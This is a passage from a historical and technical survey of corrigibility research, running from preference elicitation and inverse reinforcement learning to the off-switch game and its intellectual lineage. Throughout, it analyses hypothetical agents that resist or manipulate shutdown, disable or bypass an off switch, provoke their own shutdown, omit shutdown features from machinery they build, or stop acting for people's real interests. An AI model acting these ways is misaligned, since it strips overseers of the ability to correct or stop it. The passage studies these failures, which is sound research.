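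No single question can change that. If she says she loves prize 1, her other favourite could be prize 2 or prize 6, so a toss between prizes 1 and 2 is worth only 0.725 on average. If she says she doesn't love prize 1, the best toss is worth 0.5. A program that evaluates one question at a time, like the one by Chajewska and colleagues, will therefore ask nothing and hand over the seventh prize. But two or three correct answers always identify the pair, which raises the value from 0.75 to 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 per question, which reduces the value by at most 0.06.

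Boutilier's solution is to plan the interview as a whole. He models it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent can't see everything about its situation. Here the user's utility function is hidden, and the agent can ask questions or make a final decision. The agent is much like the value learner that Dewey described nine years later, but it chooses from a fixed set of questions and decisions. Computing exact solutions was infeasible, and Boutilier's approximate version sometimes asked nonsensical questions or got stuck in a loop.

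Boutilier also mentions that a company could use the same method to predict what customers will buy and so raise its own profit. Customers might then want to hide their preferences.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Another way to learn what people want is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward function that explains their behaviour. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace the problem back to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman posed a version of it in control theory. Russell proposed IRL in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out methods for solving it in Markov decision processes.

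Suppose someone always takes the action a* in situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward they can expect if they take action a once and then go back to their usual behaviour. A reward function fits the behaviour if

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a)

for every situation s and every alternative a.

Many reward functions pass this test. A reward of zero everywhere always passes, because it makes all behaviour equally good. If a reward function passes, doubling all its rewards gives another that passes. More realistic explanations can also be impossible to tell apart. An owner who walks to the far café every morning may prefer its coffee, enjoy the walk, or be avoiding someone at the near café. Ng and Russell suggested favouring reward functions under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This gives a definite answer, but it may not be the owner's real reason.

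The ambiguity matters little if a machine only has to copy what it sees. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their method performs nearly as well as an expert, as measured by the expert's own reward function, even if it never recovers that function. But people also want to use learned rewards in new situations. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reward function can transfer to another agent and remains a useful starting point if that agent's task is slightly different. For example, a robot might fetch the coffee so that its owner no longer has to walk to the far café. This helps an owner who likes that café's coffee, but takes the walk away from one who enjoys it.

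Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), one of the later approaches that The Gradient's *Learning from humans* lists, keeps many reward functions and gives each a probability. It assumes that people usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes. If R is a person's reward function, the chance that they take action a in situation s is

P(a | s, R) = e^(αQ(s, a)) / Σ_b e^(αQ(s, b)),

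where the sum covers all the available actions, and Q is now the expected reward if they act as well as possible afterwards. The number α measures how reliably they choose. At α = 0 they choose at random, and as α grows they make fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each reward function.

Suppose a robot thinks three possibilities are equally likely: its owner gets one point from coffee only, one point from tea only, or nothing from either. With α = 2, these owners would choose coffee 88%, 12% and 50% of the time, respectively. If the robot sees the owner choose coffee once, the probability of the first possibility rises to 59%. If it sees this five times in a row, the probability rises to 94%. A reward of zero no longer fits every pattern of choices equally well, because an indifferent owner would probably have chosen tea at least once.

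Doubling the rewards is still a problem because the robot can't tell a stronger preference from more reliable choices. An owner who gets two points from coffee and has an α of 1 makes exactly the same choices as one who gets one point and has an α of 2. This is a simple case of the difficulty that Mindermann and Armstrong later proved in general.

### An assistant that watches and helps

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2007) modelled how a machine should help a user while it is still unsure what the user wants, a question IRL leaves open. They expanded their conference paper into *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014), where they called the model a hidden-goal Markov decision process. A user picks a goal from a list, and an assistant can see the list and everything the user does, but not which goal the user picked. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximize the total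 reward from the user's point of view. It may do nothing on its turn.

After each action by the user, the assistant updates its probabilities for the goals:

new P(g) ∝ old P(g) × π(a | s, g),

where π(a | s, g) is the chance that a user with goal g would take action a in situation s. The assistant starts by assuming that users choose in the roughly rational way described by the formula with α, and corrects this as it gets to know them. It then rates each thing it could do by

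Σ_g P(g) × Q_g(s, a),

where Q_g is how well things would go if the goal were g and the assistant knew it. This is a shortcut, because it treats all doubt about the goal as if it would disappear after one move. The assistant therefore sees no value in an action that would help it find out the goal.

Fern and colleagues proved that the exact problem is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it impractical to solve in general, so they needed shortcuts. They also proved that a simple short-sighted assistant does well if its users are competent and unwanted help does them no harm. On average, it misses no more chances to help than the entropy of the goals, a measure of how uncertain it is at the start. With eight equally likely goals, this limit is three.

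Twelve computer science graduate students tried the assistant in two games. In the first, they crossed a grid of 49 squares to collect a resource such as wood, food or gold, and had to open a door at each step. The assistant opened the door it expected them to need. The better of two versions saved 55% of the players' actions on average. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal from the start would have saved 78%.

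In the second game, the students cooked one of eight recipes while the assistant fetched, mixed and heated ingredients. The better version saved 64% of their actions. A more cautious one, which waited until one recipe was much more likely than the others, saved 54%. Fern and colleagues didn't let the assistant pour anything, because pouring can't be undone. The designers built in this caution instead of relying on the assistant to work out the risk.

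They also tested the method on 810 real requests to open or save a file on a computer with 226 folders, this time with a simulated user. The assistant suggested three folders and revised its suggestions if the user ignored them. The simulated user needed an average of 1.23 clicks to reach the right folder, compared with 1.37 with an existing prediction program and 2.6 with the Windows default.

### What the early assistants left out

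Fern and colleagues assumed the user is oblivious to the assistant. But a user who knows an assistant is watching can act to make the goal obvious. If the wood and the gold are both to the north-east, but the wood is further north and the gold further east, a player who wants gold might go east first as a signal. The assistant in the game would treat this as just another route to the gold. The users in Chajewska's and Boutilier's models tell the system things only when it asks, and it treats their answers like readings from an instrument. In most inverse reinforcement learning, the person is just doing a task well. None of these models includes a human who chooses actions to teach the machine, as the human in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning can.

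This work also didn't raise the question of whether the machine would let people switch it off. LookOut's three options are close to those in the off-switch game, where a robot can act, switch itself off or let a human decide. One of Horvitz's design principles was that users should be able to dismiss an automated service easily. When LookOut appeared as an animated character, it nodded and disappeared if users told it to go away. But LookOut couldn't affect their ability to dismiss it, so it never had to calculate whether being dismissed was good. Even when it was confident enough to act without asking, the worst result was an unwanted calendar window.

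The shortcuts that worked in these settings could be dangerous in a machine that controlled its own off switch. Fern and colleagues' assistant rates its actions as if it will know the user's goal after its next move, whether or not the user can still stop it. If it could lock the switch, its rating of that action would therefore include no penalty for lost information.

### From eight recipes to 10⁴⁰⁰ houses

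For years, researchers tried these ideas only on small problems, usually with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The player sees a plan of a house, but the assistant doesn't. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake. The building area has 1,100 positions, each of which can hold one of ten types of block, including air. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses.

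A standard reinforcement learning method failed almost completely. Early in training, most blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

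Their solution was to separate guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts from the game so far which type of block belongs at each position. This takes about 11,000 probabilities, instead of one for every possible house. The network also predicts the human's next actions. The assistant uses both predictions to search through possible sequences of moves, much as the program AlphaZero does in chess. In tests with the same simulated player, the assistant built 27% of the house, compared with 7% for the best version of the standard method.

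To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated human, and the choice mattered. Simulated players that tried only to maximize their score finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Assistants trained with these players were the least helpful. The best simulated players combined planning with imitation of five real people, recorded over 18 games. The main comparison used one of them:

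| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built a house four times, in varying orders: alone, with each of the two AI assistants, and with an expert human assistant. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the player broke one extra block, it removed the others.

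The assistant treats a person's objection as evidence about a goal they share, which is the kind of correction Yudkowsky wanted in 2001. But it has no off switch to protect or disable, and its score depends on a plan that the experimenters already have. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in a similar way. A simulated user would have a task that the model can't see, and a separate judge would score whether the model had completed it by the end of the conversation. Because the judge would know the task, the model would have a reason to ask clarifying questions and less reason to fool the user. The judge would still have to recognise whether the task had really been done.

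## What did the formal models of 2015 to 2017 prove?

From 2015 to 2017, two groups of researchers built mathematical models of an AI deciding whether to let its user stop it. One group, mostly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a utility function that would make an agent accept shutdown, and found serious faults in every candidate they tried. The other group, at Berkeley, modelled a robot that learns a human's goal from the human. They proved that such a robot has a reason not to disable its off switch, provided the human uses the switch correctly.

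### Five conditions for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
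- It preserves their ability to correct it, even when it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

They study a small part of this problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function, N, for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, S, that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

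1. shuts down if they press the button;
2. has no reason to stop them from pressing it;
3. has no reason to press it itself or to get them to press it;
4. has a reason to build other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands;
5. otherwise pursues N.

The obvious combination uses S after a press and N otherwise. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points. If shutting down after a press is worth 2, a press loses the agent 8 points, so it has a reason to prevent one. If shutting down is worth 15, the agent gains from a press, and it might do something harmful on purpose to provoke its programmers into pressing the button. Setting the value of shutting down at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but if the agent's prospects improve and its work becomes worth 30, it again has a reason to prevent a press.

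Soares and colleagues therefore try a version of Armstrong's indifference method, which adjusts the compensation to the agent's prospects. If a is the agent's first action, its score after a press is S + f(a), where

f(a) = E(N | no press, a) − E(S | press, a).

Its expected score for action a is then E(N | no press, a), whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent shuts down after a press, and that it will not give up any N to make a press more or less likely. But it chooses its first action as if nobody will press the button, which leads to two failures.

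The first concerns other machines. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machinery respond to the shutdown button would take slightly longer. Machinery that keeps running after a press scores very low under S. But f rises by exactly as much as S falls, so the agent loses nothing. It will leave out the shutdown feature to save any time at all.

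In the other failure, the agent uses the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it is about to see a coin toss worth 10 points on heads and nothing on tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so E(N | no press) is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't make heads any more likely. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that its programmers would press the button.

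Soares and colleagues think that reasoning differently about "if nobody presses the button" might fix the second failure. They consider the first harder to fix because the compensation itself causes it. They add that S is difficult to write in any case. For example, an AI halfway through a construction project might endanger people by stopping its machines at once, but it would have to stay on for days to take the building down.

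They also doubt that uncertainty about the utility function would solve the problem. In their example, an agent has the goal of maximizing people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers assume they can stop any alarming behaviour by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction and is keen to find out, but it will still resist anyone who tries to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. The programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal, and the agent is uncertain only about which drug best achieves it.

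These failures do not show that the five conditions are impossible to meet together. *The shutdown problem* (2024) proved three theorems that make the difficulty more precise. They suggest that agents meeting some conditions that seem harmless will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

### A game with one shared reward

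The Berkeley group began by asking how a robot should learn what someone wants. In their 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes people do a task as efficiently as they can. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. The robot would learn more if the person took the time to show it these things and if it asked about the buttons on the machine.

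A CIRL game consists of:

- a set of states of the world, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions;
- a set of possible values of θ, a parameter that describes what the human wants;
- a reward function R(s, h, r; θ), where s is the state, h the human's action and r the robot's action;
- starting probabilities for the state and θ, and a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less.

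At the start, the human learns θ and the robot does not. At each step, both see the state, choose their actions, see what the other did and receive the same reward. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although the reward function has no term for either.

Problems in which two agents have different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each agent's best action can depend on everything the other has seen. In CIRL, θ is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees only what both players can see. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule, such as "if you want coffee, pick up the cup; if you want tea, fill the kettle". The coordinator faces a POMDP, the kind of problem that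 Boutilier used for interviews. If the world has 20 states and θ has three possible values, for example, the POMDP has 60 hidden states. The robot can therefore play as well as possible by keeping track of only the current state and its probabilities for θ.

The coordinator still has many rules to choose from. If the human has five possible actions and θ has ten possible values, there are 5¹⁰ rules, or nearly ten million, at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also does not assume that the human is rational.

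Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinator can give rules to two computer programs but can't program a human, and they leave open how a person and a robot would come to understand each other's signals. A robot that expects signals its user isn't sending can misread the user's actions, as the block-building robot did when it took an ordinary move for a message.

### Why a teacher should not simply perform

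In the paper's main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ points and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose the robot assumes that the human will make whatever is worth most. If it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is below one half, with an average of 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that the human values both equally, and makes 50 of each.

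Now suppose that θ is 0.49, so that the human very slightly prefers staples:

| The human makes | Points | The robot then makes | Points | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 points and gains 4.1 from the robot's better choice. For any θ, making one of each leads to a total of 51 points, making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92θ. The human should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). A human who only wanted to perform well would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. This proves that performing the task expertly is not always the best way to teach the robot, even if the robot expects an expert performance.

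Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea with simulated humans who guided a robot around a grid, using 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences. In one case, the expert demonstrator went straight to the most valuable place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else, while the teaching demonstrator visited both valuable areas. Robots that learned from teaching demonstrations did better than those that learned from expert demonstrations on all three of the paper's measures.

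The teaching worked best when the robot expected its teacher to make a moderate number of mistakes. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, while one that expects perfection can't distinguish between the many sets of preferences that share the same best route.

### The off-switch theorem

The off-switch game applies the same approach to one plan. The plan is worth U to the human, who knows U, while the robot has only probabilities for it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the payoffs as follows:

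| The robot's move | Human presses the switch | Human lets it continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Announce the plan and wait | 0 | U |
| Act at once | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows a plan worth U. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the expected value of waiting minus that of the better alternative:

Δ = E[U π(U)] − max{E[U], 0}.

Subtracting each alternative separately gives

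Δ = min{ E[−U(1 − π(U))], E[U π(U)] }.

The first term compares waiting with acting at once. It is the harm the human would prevent minus any good the human would block. The second term compares waiting with switching off. It is the good the human would allow minus any harm the human would fail to stop.

Theorem 1 assumes that the human always allows the plan if U is zero or more and always presses the switch if U is negative. Δ is then never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad. The proof uses the fact that such a human blocks every bad plan and no others. The first term is therefore the probability that the plan is bad times the average loss from a bad plan, and the second is the probability that the plan is good times the average gain from a good one. Neither term can be negative, so Δ, the smaller of the two, can't be negative either. If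 good and bad plans are both possible, both terms are positive, and so is Δ.

For the garage plan, which has a 90% chance of being worth +10 and a 10% chance of being worth −100, the incentive is

Δ = min{0.1 × 100, 0.9 × 10} = min{10, 9} = 9.

This is the value of the veto in the earlier calculation. The theorem shows that a similar gain exists for any beliefs that include both good and bad outcomes.

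The formula for Δ also covers a robot that is certain of U. If U is positive, the robot's alternative is to act, and

Δ = −U(1 − π(U)).

The coffee robot expected 8 points from its trip and saw a one in four chance that its owner would switch it off, so Δ is −8 × ¼ = −2. If U is negative, a robot that didn't wait would switch itself off, so Δ = U π(U), which is also zero or less. (The paper's preprint swaps these two cases.) A robot that is certain of U is therefore never better off waiting, and it is indifferent only if the human is sure to make the right choice.

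Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this kind of comparison to explain why Soares and colleagues could achieve only indifference. In their reading, the human in the shutdown problem presses the button at random, regardless of U, so the robot gains nothing by waiting, as with the neighbour's coin. In the off-switch game, whether the human presses the button depends on what the plan is worth, so the robot can gain by waiting.

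The theorem does not solve the problem in the example of the agent that drugs people. That agent thinks the plan to drug people is good whichever drug works better, so it assigns zero probability to U being negative. When someone reaches for the switch, the agent concludes that the person is making a mistake. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this because, in the model, it has the right standard, U, and faces a human whose choices reliably reflect U.

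### When the human makes mistakes

People do not always use a switch correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. To model less extreme cases, they use a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)).

The larger β is, the more mistakes the human makes. With β = 10, the garage owner would wrongly block the good plan 27% of the time but would allow the disastrous one about once in 22,000. Waiting for this owner is worth 6.6 points, less than the 9 for a perfect owner but far more than 0.

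The second theorem covers a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². A standard identity for that distribution gives

E[U π(U)] = μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)],

where π′(U) is the rate at which the chance of permission rises as the plan gets better. Subtracting the value of the robot's best alternative leaves

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(correction).

A correction is any case in which the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because the human responds to the plan's value. This gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the human's sensitivity to U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the corrections were random.

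Suppose the robot expects a plan to be worth 10 on average, and the owner's impression of the plan's value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. If the robot's own uncertainty also has a standard deviation of 10, then

Δ = 100 × 0.0220 − 10 × 0.240 ≈ −0.2,

so it would rather act without asking. If the robot's standard deviation is 20, then

Δ = 400 × 0.0161 − 10 × 0.327 ≈ 3.2,

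and it waits. The owner is equally fallible in both cases, and only the robot's confidence has changed.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, considered the normal distribution and this error curve unrealistic and did without both. In their version, the robot's best move depends on five numbers: the probability that the plan is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's chance of judging it correctly in each case. Correcting a misprint in their condition, the robot should wait rather than act when

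P(bad) × P(press | bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(press | good) × average gain.

The left side is the harm the human would prevent, and the right side is the good the human would block. Suppose the toddler's car has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that would make driving on worth −1,000 points, and driving on is otherwise worth 10. A toddler who presses the switch half the time, whether or not there is a fault, prevents 0.5 points of harm on average and blocks 5 points of good, so the car should not offer the choice. An adult who notices 90% of faults and presses by mistake 1% of the time prevents 0.9 points of harm and blocks 0.1 points of good, so the car should defer.

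Five numbers are enough only if the chance of a mistake depends on whether the plan is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is. If people are more careful when more is at stake, as in the Berkeley model, the robot also needs to know how much more careful they are.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how few mistakes it can take to make a confident robot stop deferring. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to Alice between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking her first is worth 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking and obeying is worth

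0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Once ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. Alice's answers could mislead Rob because the phone line is bad, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Neth thinks it would be unwise to make Rob ignore these possibilities, since a machine that assumed people never mislead would be bad at dealing with people.

The limit is so low because Rob expects a bad booking to lose only 5 points on average. If a bad booking lost 100, asking would remain better until ε reached about 20%. A robot therefore tolerates more human error when it thinks it could do great harm. But it judges the possible harm by its own prior about what people want, so if people make mistakes, whether it defers depends on that prior. This leads to Neth's more serious objection. Neth suspects that a good prior is as hard to write as an exact description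 of what people want, which the off-switch game seemed to make unnecessary. A robot confident that people wouldn't mind a permanently orange sky might carry out a climate plan with that side effect without asking anyone.

### The price of too much uncertainty

Uncertainty strengthens the robot's incentive to wait, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why making it as uncertain as possible would be a mistake. In their example, a company designs a robot for a customer it has not met, and the robot gets a rough indication of what this customer wants. The company could make the robot more willing to wait by having it treat the indication as less reliable than it is. But the robot is most useful to customers when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

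The loss was larger when the robot had more plans to choose from. Suppose there are ten possible chores, the owner wants one of them, and the robot has a hint that is right 80% of the time. If the robot follows the hint, the owner will approve its first proposal eight times out of ten. A robot that treats the hint as worthless and picks a chore at random is still willing to be switched off, but the owner will approve only one in ten of its first proposals.

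### When the robot has other information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself, like the valley AI in Yudkowsky's argument about fully updated deference.

The robot may also know something about the plan that the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with an AI that helps someone delete files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one version, and only the AI knows which. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

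| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the human has to decide without knowing which version its code is for. Her best rule is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has version 2.0, for an average score of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair can do better if the AI waits only when it has code for version 2.0 and runs code for version 1.0 without asking, since that loses one point at worst. If the human keeps the same rule, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do, so an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human still bypasses the switch half the time.

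Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always wait without loss if its observations add nothing relevant to what the human already knows, as in the original off-switch game. If the human's observations add nothing to what the AI knows, the AI never needs to wait. Between these extremes, trying to make the AI more deferential by giving the human more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes it wait less often. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also have this effect, although it never lowers the best score they can achieve.

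The problem in the file example disappears if the AI tells her which code it has, because she can then allow only the combinations that work, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. But an AI that knew far more than its users might not be able to tell them everything relevant, and such AIs are the main reason to worry about off switches.

### Machines that do not value learning

Neth's other objection applies even if people always send accurate signals. The robot's reason to wait depends on Good's theorem, which holds only if an agent trusts the way it will update. Neth doubts that a real machine could be certain of following Bayes' rule. Exact updating takes too much computation in many realistic problems, and any physical machine can malfunction. If an agent assigns even a small probability to updating wrongly, there are some possible decisions in which it should refuse free information.

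Designers who want a cautious machine might also choose a different decision rule, one that gives extra weight to the worst possible result. A machine that follows this rule can have a reason to avoid evidence, because the evidence might mislead it.

Neth sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI will be safe. Strong assumptions about how it reasons lead to strong theorems but may not hold for real machines, and weakening them to cover more machines means proving much less. Neth argues that a single case in which a machine refuses to learn, or to defer, could do irreversible harm, and that nobody has given a good reason to think such cases are rare, as a defender of the off-switch game might claim. Neth still accepts the broad idea of teaching machines what people want as they go along, but thinks it needs firmer foundations.

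## Which ideas did those models inherit, and which did they find again?

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that a machine unsure of its goal would want to stay correctable, and the Berkeley group proved a version of this in 2016. The group could have got the idea from him, directly or through someone who had read him. It could also have reached it through robotics and decision theory without knowing that part of his work.

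A link between two works is documented if the later authors cite or thank the earlier ones, or otherwise say they drew on their work. It is possible if the later authors had contact with the earlier work but do not credit it for the idea. If the record shows no contact, there is no evidence of a link, but this does not prove independence, because people leave out sources they know. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the reasoning behind their theorem "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information", yet they cite neither Good nor anyone else for it. They knew that theorem and probably expected their readers to know it too.

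### How the shutdown problem reached Berkeley

On the podcast AXRP, Dylan Hadfield-Menell said that the off-switch paper "came from two places". One was the corrigibility paper by Soares and colleagues, whose ideas the group wanted to translate into a game between a human and a robot. The other was Russell's experience of discussing AI risk with other researchers, who often brought up the possibility of turning a machine off. The group thought these researchers were missing a fairly simple point about incentives, which Omohundro had made in 2008.

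The corrigibility paper came out of the Friendly AI tradition. In *New paper* (2014), the post announcing it, MIRI presented corrigibility as a new problem area in Friendly AI research. Yudkowsky and Armstrong were two of the paper's four authors.

Hadfield-Menell, in *The Off Switch*, the slides for a talk at a 2016 MIRI programme, quoted the paper's four requirements for a corrigible AI and called the robot's task "the shutdown problem". The slides also record how the group got from the inherited problem to its own answer. An ordinary reward function gives the robot a reason either to disable the switch or to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell considered three repairs:

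- The designer could penalise the robot for switching itself off, but would then have to list every bad action in advance.
- The designer could make the robot believe that people will always press the switch at the right moment and never otherwise. If this is true, it is unclear why anyone needs the switch, and if it is false, the robot has a wrong picture of the world.
- The designer could make the robot indifferent to shutdown, as Soares and colleagues proposed, but an indifferent robot has no reason to keep the switch working.

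The talk's conclusion was that the robot should value shutdown differently when a human chooses it. The group had just published cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which provided a way to do this.

The theorem keeps two of the conditions that Soares and colleagues set for a shutdown button. The agent should have no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button and no reason to press it on its own. On the slides these became "incentives for corrigibility" and "incentives for functionality", and the robot's overall incentive to wait, Δ, is the smaller of the two. There is therefore documentary evidence that the problem and part of its formal statement came from Friendly AI research.

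The origin of the solution is harder to trace. In their paper, Soares and colleagues had discussed agents that are uncertain about their utility function, but they doubted that uncertainty would make such agents accept shutdown and argued against relying on it. The Berkeley group credits them with the problem and with the idea of indifference, but not with the suggestion that uncertainty might help.

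### What the Berkeley papers cite

The off-switch paper cites 13 works, including Turing's radio talk, Omohundro's paper, the corrigibility paper, the model of assistance by Fern and colleagues, and a paper by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong on interrupting a machine while it learns. It does not cite the 2001 Friendly AI design, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Dewey's value learners or Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

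In the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine, and return to it at the end when they propose building machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". They cite *Superintelligence* once, for the remark that the problem has long-term implications. Most of their other references are to work on inverse reinforcement learning, teaching and game theory. They do not cite Soares, Dewey, Yudkowsky or Horvitz.

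*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021), a doctoral thesis that includes both models, names IRL as the technical starting point. Its bibliography of 181 works includes *Superintelligence* but nothing by Dewey and nothing with Yudkowsky as first author. It also includes older work on machines that guess what people want, such as a 1969 entry on "Do What I Mean" software, which worked out what a programmer had intended and corrected the errors automatically.

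Both Berkeley papers also draw on economics, which Friendly AI and the early assistants made little use of. Economists study how an employer should choose incentives for an employee, and they have long known that people paid for one thing will neglect another. The thesis gives the example of a repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair and so encourages them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The off-switch paper also cites work on incomplete contracts. Nobody can write a contract that covers every case, just as Dewey's designers could not write a utility function that did. The Berkeley group notes that an employee has desires of their own, whereas a robot goes wrong only because its designers could not specify the right reward.

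None of the four reviewers whose reviews of the CIRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were published by a leading machine learning conference asked for more history or mentioned Friendly AI or value learners. One called the discussion of related work "very comprehensive", and another doubted that the contribution was new but named no earlier proposal. This suggests that leaving out this earlier work was normal in the field, though four reviewers are a small sample.

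Russell, at least, knew about Friendly AI. The 2010 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig that both papers cite, summarises a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky on the subject. According to the summary, designers should build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They therefore need checks and balances, and utility functions that stay friendly as the machine changes. The summary does not describe a machine that treats its own goal as a hypothesis.

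The idea may also have reached the CIRL paper indirectly. Dewey thanked Yudkowsky in the 2011 paper on value learners, Bostrom restated Dewey's formula in *Superintelligence*, and the CIRL paper cites that book. These links are documented, but they don't establish that this particular idea passed from Yudkowsky to the CIRL paper.

The Berkeley authors may also have had reasons to leave things out of their papers. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell described part of the motivation for CIRL as "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015", when concern about existential risk was close to taboo among AI researchers. He was referring to people's limited ability to tell advanced systems what they want, not to any earlier author, but his remark still means that the published papers are an incomplete record of what the group had in mind.

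### Idea by idea

Another precursor is the theory of teaching. The CIRL paper cites work from 1993 onwards, beginning with Sally Goldman and colleagues, on how a teacher can choose the examples that best help a student learn. The record for each idea is as follows.

| Idea | Earliest statement found | Form in 2015 to 2017 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The goal refers to something outside the machine | Yudkowsky, 2001 | The robot maximizes the human's reward without knowing what it is | Documented from Fern and colleagues for a user's hidden goal; possible from Bostrom for the general idea |
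| Human signals are evidence about the goal | Kalman, 1964, for control systems; Russell, 1998, for behaviour in general | A press of the switch is evidence that the plan is bad | Documented, from IRL |
| Uncertainty gives a reason to defer | Yudkowsky, 2001 | The off-switch theorem | Possible, through Soares and colleagues |
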